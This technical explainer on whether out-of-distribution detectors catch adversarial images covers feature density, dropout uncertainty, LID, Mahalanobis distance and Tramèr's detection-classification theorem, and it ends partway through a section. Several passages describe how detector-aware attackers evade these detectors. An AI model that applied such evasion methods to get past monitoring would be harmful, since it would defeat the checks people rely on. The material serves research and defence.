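# Out-of-distribution detectors as defences against adversarial inputs

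## What an out-of-distribution detector measures and why attacks were expected to trigger it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from some reference data and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Engineers add these detectors to machine-learning models because a model returns an answer for any input, even when none of its possible answers is right. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and the detector is meant to flag that photograph.

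Adversarial inputs pose a different problem. An attacker uses optimisation to alter an input so that a model gives a wrong output, and with images the change is often too small for a person to notice. Whether an OOD detector catches these inputs depends on which quantity it computes and on what one compares the attack with. One might expect it to catch them because it flags abnormal inputs, and an attacked input is in some sense abnormal.

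### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in the popular CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network transforms this list layer by layer, and the numbers in its inner layers are called hidden features. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier labels the picture with the most probable class.

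Detectors use evidence from different points along this path. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two common families. Logit-based detectors use the classifier's output, and the simplest flags an input when the probability of the predicted class is low. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's hidden features lie from those of the training images, often by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a class average, scaled by how much the data normally vary in each direction. Other detectors replace the classifier with a density model, which estimates how probable an input is. Most detectors produce a single score and compare it with a threshold. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the usual rule as flagging input x if o(x) ≥ τ, where o(x)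 is the score and τ is the threshold.

The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Suppose twenty harmless images have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. A threshold of 19.5 flags one of the twenty, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If four attacked images then have scores of 8.5, 15.5, 18.5 and 25, the detector catches only the last.

A common summary figure, the AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores as more anomalous than a random harmless input. In the example, the four attacked images outscore 8, 15, 18 and 20 of the 20 harmless images respectively. The attack therefore scores higher in 61 of the 80 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 76%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means that attacks tend to score as less anomalous than harmless inputs. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and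 still miss three attacks out of four. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million harmless inputs a day would have 50,000 false alarms to deal with. The rate also stays at 5% only if later harmless inputs resemble those used to set the threshold.

### The manifold argument

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a nearly invisible change that made the network misclassify the image. They described the altered images as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find.

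Most lists of 3,072 pixel values look like television static. In a popular view of image data, natural images occupy a thin region among them, called the data manifold. Changing a cat's pose or lighting keeps an image on the manifold, but changing pixels independently does not. An adversarial change matches no natural variation of this kind, so it should push the image off the manifold, and a detector of unusual inputs should flag it. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) took the claim that adversarial images lie off the manifold as their working assumption in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) offered evidence for it in *PixelDefend*, finding that attacked images fell mainly in regions to which a density model gave low probability, across all the attacks and classifiers they tested.

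*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated how many dimensions are filled by the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class, and by all the inputs that a standard network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. One measure, based on how the variance spreads over directions, gave about 10 for the natural images and about 3,060 for the network's region. Another, based on distances between near neighbours, gave about 20 and at least 500. The network therefore classifies as "cat" a vast number of images that no person would call a cat, and because the region is so large, some part of it lies close to any picture.

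This supports the claim that attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't yet give a way to recognise them, because random noise leaves the manifold too. If we approximate the natural images near a given picture as a flat sheet of 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a change in a random direction has on average only 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of its squared length inside the sheet, so harmless random noise moves a picture about as far off the manifold as a change of that size can.

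The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents the off-manifold account alongside several competing hypotheses, including the view that adversarial inputs fill large, high-dimensional regions instead of small pockets.

### Unusual in which respect?

Expecting a detector to flag an abnormal input assumes that the input is abnormal in the particular statistic the detector computes. An input that looks odd to a person, or has unusual pixel values, may still be normal in that statistic.

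Jaziri and colleagues give two examples of how changes in an image's pixels can differ in size from changes in the network's features. An attacked image has nearly the same pixels as the original but can produce very different activations deeper in the network. An image with a few pixels painted black looks plainly odd, yet the network's features and output may hardly change. A detector that works on pixels and one that works on features would therefore disagree about which of the two images is more unusual.

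The same problem occurs without an attacker. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested a Mahalanobis detector on its features using images of dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. Li and colleagues conclude that such detectors identify atypical features or uncertain predictions, which is different from identifying inputs from a new distribution.

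Confidence-based detectors are especially vulnerable to attacks that end inside the regions Salvatore and colleagues measured. By definition, the network classifies inputs in these regions with over 90% confidence, so such an attack produces a confident wrong answer, and a detector that flags only low confidence misses it.

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often this kind of failure happens. They attacked the classifier, not the detector, and changed each colour value by at most one of its 255 steps. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, nine detector set-ups flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Flagging 5% of images at random would have done about as well as the worst of them. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the detector based on softmax confidence flagged 0.06%.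 Larger changes may be easier to detect, but these were large enough for an attack.

Chen and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that such images belong with the familiar data, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise criticises earlier work for treating attacked versions of familiar images as out-of-distribution, arguing that this causes needless alarms. Jaziri and colleagues, by contrast, list adversarial changes as a form of covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct labels as they were. The disagreement is largely over what counts as out-of-distribution. A defender can leave it unresolved and measure how often the detector flags attacks and how often it flags other inputs.

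### Why a small attack beats large noise

The gap between an optimised change and a random one follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space, and it can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each of the d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The score is w·x, where x is the input and w is the list of weights, and its sign decides the class. Since w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, adding a change δ of length e moves the score by w·δ. This product equals e‖w‖cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and δ. An attacker who knows w can point δ in the same direction, so that cos θ is 1 and the score moves by e‖w‖, the most that any change of length e can achieve.

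A random change is δ = e·u, where u is a direction drawn uniformly from all directions. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one lies along w, u is still uniform, and the score moves by e‖w‖u₁, where u₁ is the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all the axes are alike, so each square averages 1/d. This means u₁ has a typical size of 1/√d, and it averages zero. A random change therefore moves the score by about e‖w‖/√d, up or down.

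With d = 3,072, ‖w‖ = 1 and e = 0.5, the attack moves the score by 0.5, about 55 times as much as the noise, which moves it by about 0.009. The chance that a random direction achieves even a tenth of the attack's effect is about three in a hundred million. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each number by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If the decision boundary lies 0.5 away, the attack can cross it with a change of this size, but random noise would typically need a length of about 28. Noise of that length alters every number by around half of its full range, which would obscure most of the picture.

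Early experiments match the arithmetic. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues drove a linear classifier to 100% error with attacks that changed each pixel by 0.062 on average. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel produced 5% error, and noise of 0.3 produced 15.6%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) centres on the linear argument that many tiny changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to one large change in the output, while random ones mostly cancel. In the same paper, networks trained with random noise as a protection still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 18% for a network trained on attacks.

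Real networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d factor still holds if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by fitting, at each point of the boundary between two classes, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, over all points and both sides, so a flat boundary has κ = 0.

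Their theorem also covers cases between attack and noise. An attacker who can search only the space spanned by m random directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. Setting m = d gives the unrestricted attack, and m = 1 gives pure noise and the factor √d. For curved boundaries, the result requires κ times the distance to the boundary to be less than roughly 0.2·m/d. This condition is strict when m = 1. With 3,072 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must then be more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

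Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks and three image collections, with 1,000 images for each network. The measured lengths were within about 10% of the prediction on average, for searches confined to as few as 1% of the dimensions. For the large photographs in ImageNet, √d is about 400. The formula also implies that an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived the √d scaling for two standard types of random noise on linear classifiers and found that the predictions also held for deep image classifiers.

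*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along attack directions than along random ones. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why attacks exist. It counts less against the theorem, which restricts the shape of the boundary, not the network's behaviour elsewhere.

### The classifier's output is not the detector's score

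The comparison so far is about how far a change moves the classifier's output. A detector that computes something else may rank attack and noise in the opposite order. For example, a detector for the same linear classifier could measure movement along a direction v at right angles to w. The attack lies entirely along w, so it doesn't change the detector's reading. Noise of the same length changes the reading by about e‖v‖/√d. The harmless noise therefore produces the larger signal, although its effect on the classifier is 55 times smaller than the attack's.

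Results for practical detectors also depend on the statistic. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen detectors on attacked images. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that raises the classifier's error in many small steps, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 43.6% on CIFAR-10, worse than guessing, while a Mahalanobis detector reached 84.5% on the same images. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, softmax confidence did better, with 86.9% against 79.6% for Mahalanobis. This is probably because DeepFool stops close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low, while projected gradient descent continues past it. The claim that OOD detectors catch attacks is therefore definite only if it specifies both the statistic and the attack.

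### Four comparisons

Four comparisons make such a claim testable, and each closes off a different way of being misled.

The minimum test of a detector is to compare its scores on attacked and clean inputs. If the scores overlap heavily, the detector is useless against that attack. If they separate, the detector is responding to some change in the input, which might be only the presence of noise.

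A matched control helps show whether a detector responds to an attack's optimisation or to any change of the same size. The control is the same input altered at random by the same amount, using noise of equal norm for an image or a random string as long as the attacker's for a text prompt. If the attack and the control trigger the detector equally often, the detector measures disturbance in general.

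Ordinary use also brings benign shift, which means harmless changes such as image compression or a new topic of conversation. Jaziri and colleagues found that several detectors scored attacked and flipped CIFAR-10 images close to normal ones, and scored images of butterflies and handwritten digits as much further out of distribution. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would probably also flag many of the flipped images. A statistic should be called attack-specific only if it responds more to attacks than to either matched controls or benign shift.

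Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, distinguish adversaries who do not know that a detector exists, those who know its type but not its details, and those who know it completely. A detector-aware attacker optimises against the detector as well as the model, so results against an unaware attacker are weak evidence of how well a detector resists an aware one. When Chen and colleagues aimed their one-step changes at the detectors, the share of unfamiliar images that the best detector on CIFAR-10 missed rose from 4% to 99%. Density models, which were used to produce the early evidence for the manifold argument, have the same weakness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirms that they detect attacks that ignore them, but shows that an attacker who takes the density model into account can produce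 misclassified images that it rates as more probable than the natural originals.

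## Feature density and model uncertainty tested against noise of equal size

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues tried to detect attacked images without flagging noisy ones, so their experiment already included a matched control. They measured how closely an image's features in a classifier resemble those of the training images, and how much the classifier's prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off. Both measures changed more under most attacks than under noise of the same size. Other researchers soon found attacks that evade both, and the detection rates published in 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest.

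### Density in the last hidden layer

Let φ(x) be the list of an image x's features in the network's last hidden layer. If the network labels x "cat", the density detector compares φ(x) with the features of the cats in the training data:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over every training image xᵢ of the predicted class, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly an image's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training cat at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the total, and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001. A low total means few training cats have features similar to those of x, and the detector flags x when the total falls below a threshold.

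The comparison uses the network's predicted class, which may not be the picture's true class. If an attack makes the network label a dog "cat", the picture passes only if its features resemble those of real cats. Feinman and colleagues tracked a few handwritten digits through each step of an attack. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. They expected attacked images to end up near, but not among, the wrong class's training images.

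### Variance under dropout

An attacked image can still land so close to the wrong class's features that its density looks normal. For such cases Feinman and colleagues added a second signal based on dropout, a training technique that switches off hidden units at random so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs disagreed. If ŷₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t, and there are T runs, the uncertainty is

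U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ ŷₜ‖²

U is the average squared length of the outputs minus the squared length of their average, which equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If two runs give cat and dog probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the average squared length is 0.66 and the squared length of the average is 0.58, so U is 0.08. If both runs give (0.9, 0.1), U is zero, whether or not the picture shows a cat.

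The theoretical argument for this signal is that a network with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps many plausible settings of the network's weights and measures uncertainty by how far their predictions differ. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) adds that the variance is the leading term in a series for the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. Mutual information measures how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the prediction, and according to the paper it rises for images far from the data manifold.

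### Pairing each attack with noise

Feinman and colleagues tested five attacks on classifiers for the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They made a noisy counterpart for each attacked image.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. One version, BIM-A, stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary. The control for all three attacks was Gaussian noise, scaled so that the average L2 norm of the change (its straight-line length) equalled the attack's. On any single image, the noise and the attack may therefore differ in size.

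The other two attacks alter a limited number of pixels. JSMA picks the pixels that most influence the chosen wrong class, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. For both, the researchers made the control by flipping the same number of randomly chosen pixels to their darkest or brightest value.

Random noise changes a classifier's output far less than an optimised perturbation of the same size, so the classifier still labels most noisy images correctly. On CIFAR-10, it was right on 82.6% of ordinary test images and 79.2% of noisy ones. The attacks reduced its accuracy to between 0.2% and 7%. Noisy images are counted as harmless because a detector that rejected them would discard many correct answers. This argument is weaker on SVHN, where noise reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%.

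The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Its first two columns of figures compare each attacked image with its own noisy counterpart, so a signal that did not distinguish the two would score about 50%.

| Attack | More uncertain than its noisy counterpart | Less dense than its noisy counterpart | AUROC, both signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.2% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| BIM-A | 83.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
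| BIM-B | 3.6% | 99.1% | 95.4% |
| JSMA | 87.4% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 88.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

Noise of equal size accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty signal. The model was more uncertain about Carlini-Wagner images than about their clean originals in 92.9% of cases, and more uncertain about them than about noisy images in 88.2%. For FGSM, the figures were 74.7% and 68.2%. Feature density and model uncertainty also separated FGSM images less well than those from any other attack, even though FGSM changed the images by about as much on average as the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

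To compute the AUROCs, Feinman and colleagues combined the two signals by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each, and counted both clean and noisy images as harmless. With all attacks pooled, the AUROC was 85.5% on CIFAR-10, 90.2% on SVHN and 92.6% on MNIST. If clean and noisy images are equally numerous, each of these figures is the average of the AUROC against clean images and the AUROC against noisy ones. The AUROC against noisy images on CIFAR-10 could therefore be as low as 71%, although the paired results suggest that it is higher. The regression also learned its weights from images made with the same attacks, so these AUROCs do not show how well it would detect a new one.

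### An attack that lowers uncertainty

The model was less uncertain about BIM-B images than about their noisy counterparts in about 96% of cases, the reverse of the pattern for every other attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, attribute this to where the attack stops. BIM-A leaves an image at the decision boundary, where switching off a few hidden units can change the label. BIM-B pushes it deep into the wrong class's region, where that class still scores well above the others with half of the units missing, so the 50 runs give similar predictions.

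Density still worked on BIM-B, and better than on any other attack. This is probably because the extra steps keep raising the wrong class's score, whether or not any real image has such features, and so move the image past that class's training examples.

Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on the dropout uncertainty of FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and tested it on BIM-B images. Because of the reversal, its AUROC was 2.65%, far worse than guessing. The same kind of detector reached 97.3% when trained on BIM-B images, because it had learned to treat low uncertainty as the warning sign. Uncertainty thus carries about as much information in both cases, but a defender has to know the attack to know whether high or low uncertainty is the warning sign. An alarm for both very high and very low uncertainty would catch both kinds of image but raise more false alarms, and an attacker could still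 aim for a level in between.

Attackers can also search directly for inputs with low uncertainty. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) describes a search for the smallest change to an image that gives a wrong answer with over 95% confidence without raising the model's uncertainty. The search succeeded against Gaussian process classifiers, a different kind of Bayesian model, and almost all the altered images looked like their originals.

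In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined several papers that had reported Bayesian networks detecting or resisting attacks, including *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They found errors in the published code, and when they corrected the errors, the favourable results disappeared. They then trained networks using four approximations to Bayesian inference, including dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is usually taken as the reference standard but is too slow for large networks. Detection failed even when the attack targeted only the label and ignored the uncertainty. Small changes to ordinary images could also make the networks reject them, so an attacker can cause false alarms.

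### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed a third statistic, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), because points can have the same density even when their neighbours are arranged differently. LID estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. In their example, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours and the same average distance to them, but the LID is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

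The idea comes from how volumes grow. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, or 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, or 2³. If the number of neighbours within reach of a point grows like the radius to the power m, the data around it are roughly m-dimensional. Ma and colleagues estimate m from the distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

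LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The second arrangement is typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have high LIDs because their neighbours come from more than one data manifold, and the manifolds together span more dimensions than any single one.

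Ma and colleagues' detector computes one LID value for each layer of the network, using an image's nearest neighbours among 100 randomly chosen clean images (the 20 nearest for CIFAR-10). Logistic regression then combines the values from all the layers. Following Feinman and colleagues' design, they trained it on clean, noisy and attacked images, treating the clean and noisy ones as a single harmless class. They reasoned that a network ought to tolerate random noise, so an alarm on a noisy image is a mistake. In a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the final-layer LID scores of the clean and noisy versions were nearly the same, while those of Carlini-Wagner images were much higher.

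LID had an AUROC of 98.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for density and uncertainty combined. The test used equal numbers of clean and noisy images, so 98.9% is the average of LID's AUROCs for the two kinds, and its AUROC for separating attacked images from noisy ones must have been at least 97.8%. Because the noise was equal in size to the attack, this is strong evidence that LID responds to this attack and not merely to disturbance. LID's AUROC against FGSM was 82.4%.

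The result depended on how Ma and colleagues had set up the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which fixes how far the wrong class's score must exceed that of its nearest rival, and they left it at zero. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, raised it in steps from 0 to 40 and trained a new detector on the attack at each setting. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images detected fell from 89% to 40%, and the AUROC from 99% to 83%. A single detector trained on all the settings together caught less than 45% of images at every setting, including zero, where the separately trained detector had caught 89%. A related attack that also keeps the total of the pixel changes small evaded the detector even with confidence at zero, and in one version only 43% of its images were detected.

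Lu and colleagues also tried transferred attacks, which an attacker prepares on one network and uses on another. On CIFAR-10 the detectors flagged only 1% to 23% of these images, but most of the images were not successful attacks. At the zero confidence setting, the target network still labelled 96% of the transferred Carlini-Wagner images correctly, and passing such images is what Ma and colleagues wanted a detector to do with noise. The MNIST results are better evidence of failure. At the highest confidence setting, the related attack cut the target network's accuracy to about 2%, and the detectors caught only 31% of the attack's images.

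Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness on CIFAR-10. They used a high-confidence attack that was not designed to evade the detector and changed each colour value by less than four of its 255 steps. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the LID detector passed 97% of the attacked images as harmless, almost the same as the 98% of clean images it passed.

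Ma and colleagues had tested their detector against an attack designed with it in mind, and the attack failed between 95.7% and 100% of the time. Athalye and colleagues traced this to the optimisation. The attack moved an image relative to its current nearest neighbours, but other images became the nearest as it moved, so the search kept going in unhelpful directions. The failure was therefore weak evidence of the detector's strength. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that Ma and colleagues presented LID mainly as a way to study attacks, but ask whether a high LID is a property of adversarial inputs in general or a by-product of certain attacks. *GradID* (2025) applies intrinsic dimension to a network's gradients, which describe how its error would respond to changes in its weights, and its hypothesis is that attacks have a lower dimension than natural images.

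### The re-test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' signals. They used their own attack and tested attackers who knew nothing about the detector, only its type, or everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than originally reported even against the attacker who knew nothing. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten.

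Three of the detectors were extra neural networks trained to recognise attacks. One of them caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST made without knowledge of the detector, but an attacker who knew about it evaded it every time with changes only 10% larger. Another detector looked for unusual activity in the directions along which images normally vary least, and on MNIST it found a clear difference between natural and attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the image border, where natural digits are almost always exactly black and attacked ones were slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. The re-test also covered a statistical test that Grosse and colleagues had designed for whole batches of images.

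Carlini and Wagner found that kernel density worked on MNIST against attacks that did not take the detector into account, but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues, however, had reported that 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner images had a lower density than their originals. The two groups used different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues' version limited the number of altered pixels, and its changes had an average L2 norm of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 norm itself, and on one undefended CIFAR-10 network they needed an average of only 0.17. The classifiers also differed, but the larger changes probably produced much of the difference in density that Feinman and colleagues saw. On MNIST, an attacker who took the density detector into account could also get past it, though the L2 norm of the changes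 had to grow from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice them.

Dropout uncertainty held up best of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested. It caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacks were not designed to evade it. Their first attack designed to evade it failed, with 60% of the images still caught. They then replaced the quantity they were optimising, which was badly scaled, and fooled the classifier and detector together 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this required changes about five times as large as usual, with an L2 norm of 1.1, but a person still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner call dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break, and they regard randomisation as the most promising direction for further work.

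They concluded that nobody had yet found an intrinsic property that separates adversarial inputs from natural ones. They advised detector designers to test against strong attacks and informed attackers, to test on datasets besides MNIST, and to report the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt that a better detector will succeed where others have been broken. Tramèr counts a model that can either label or reject inputs as robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Any such model can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and labels x correctly under every change up to ε/2.

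The classifier first runs the detector on the input it receives, x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier copies the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and copies the label of that input. If the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts in that range, so the classifier's answer is right. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

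Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. A rejection option therefore at most doubles the size of change that a model can withstand.

The result applies only to detectors that must handle every change within a given distance, so it does not rule out one that catches a particular attack designed without knowledge of the detector. The distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of an adversarial sticker's size does not. The theorem does not provide a practical classifier, because the search is far too slow to carry out with a neural network. Using the theorem as an argument also assumes that unlimited computing time would not by itself make classifiers robust. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is true, but cites evidence that classifiers lack training data rather than computation.

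With that premise, the theorem can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into the robust classifiers they imply, and 12 of these would have been far better than any classifier known in 2021. Ma and colleagues' MNIST results imply a classifier that is right on at least 99% of digits under changes with an L2 norm of up to 2.1, while the best existing classifier reached 72%. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results imply at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best existing classifier. None of the papers had claimed that its method implied such an advance in classification. Most had measured detection against fixed attacks, and Tramèr's conversion treats those figures as if they held against the worst possible attack. Detectors and classifiers match closely when a mathematical guarantee rules out overstated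 results. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8 of 255 steps, and a certified classifier reached 39% for changes half as large.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) builds on the theorem by combining rejection with transduction, in which the model adapts to the unlabelled test inputs before making predictions. It derives better bounds on how much data robust learning needs.

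### Current detectors and attacks on their own scores

The statistics of 2017 and 2018 are still in use. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes kernel density, LID, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance in models that relate images to text, such as CLIP. It reports high AUROCs, including against attackers who know the method. However, its detectors train on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, without the noisy images that Feinman and colleagues included.

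*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested its detector on images with Gaussian noise from CIFAR-C, a standard collection of corrupted pictures. The detector had an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.99, and the paper concludes that such noise does not trigger the detector. But CIFAR-C adds noise at preset strengths, so the noise was not matched to the size of each attack.

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors in turn, optimising directly against each detector's own score. They allowed changes of up to 8 of 255 steps per colour value. Two of the detectors used the classifier's output, one through its highest probability and the other through energy, a score calculated from all the logits. The other two used hidden features, through a simplified Mahalanobis distance and logistic regression on activations respectively. None of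 the four used kernel density or dropout variance.

On CIFAR-10, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, each of the four detectors missed between 98% and 100% of successful attacks. The AUROCs ranged from 0.6% to 3.0%, which means that in almost every pairing of an attacked image with a clean one, the attacked image scored as more normal. BIM-B images had produced a similar reversal in a detector that flags high uncertainty, but here the attacker caused it on purpose.

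Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks aimed at both networks. It flags an image when it assigns a low probability to the class that the classifier chose. Under direct attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 79%, and 57% of successful attacks got past it. Its resistance came from the training on attacks, since the AUROC fell from 82% to 1% in a comparison run without it. The verifier resisted two kinds of attack that were not used in training about equally well, provided they kept to the same limit on each colour value. When the limit was on the attack's L2 norm instead, 96% of successful attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, compared with 38% on STL-10, which has larger photographs. All these figures compare attacked images with clean ones, so they don't show how often random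 noise of the same size would set off the verifier.

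## Mahalanobis distance as one detector for unfamiliar and attacked images

Before 2018, researchers usually tested a detector on unfamiliar images or on attacked ones, but not both. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed one score for both tasks, the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the nearest class average, although they fitted their detector separately for each task. The distance catches many attacks that confidence scores miss, but attackers who know about such detectors can usually evade them. Mahalanobis distance remains a standard baseline, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* compared its own method with it in 2026.

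### Distance scaled by the spread of the data

To build the detector, an engineer runs the training images through a finished classifier and records their features φ(x). The average over the images of class c is the class mean μ_c. A covariance matrix S records how much each feature varies around its class mean, and how each pair of features varies together. All the classes share one S. The distance for a new image x is

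D(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance D(x) is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with the squared difference in each direction divided by the variance of the data in that direction. Lee and colleagues use −D(x) as a confidence score, so a large distance means low confidence.

Suppose there are two features and one class, centred at (0, 0). The features vary independently, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. An image at (5, 0) is far from the centre, but in the direction in which the data vary most, so D is only 5²/25 = 1. An image at (0, 2) is less than half as far from the centre, but D is 2²/0.25 = 16. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a threshold of 5.99 gives 5% false alarms. Only the image at (0, 2) exceeds this threshold and triggers the alarm. About 3 normal images in 10,000 would score as high as 16.

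Correlation between features has a similar effect. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a step to (1, 1) gives D = 1.05, while a step to (1, −1) gives D = 20. Each feature has an ordinary value in both cases, but features that normally rise and fall together rarely take the values (1, −1).

An attack may well push features in a direction where they rarely vary, and the distance would then reveal it. But the distance does not depend on why the features moved. In the first example, nearly 60% of steps of length 2 in random directions would also cross the threshold. Random noise added to an image's pixels passes through the network before it reaches the features, so only an experiment can show how often it sets off a real detector.

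### Why the distance can expose a confident mistake

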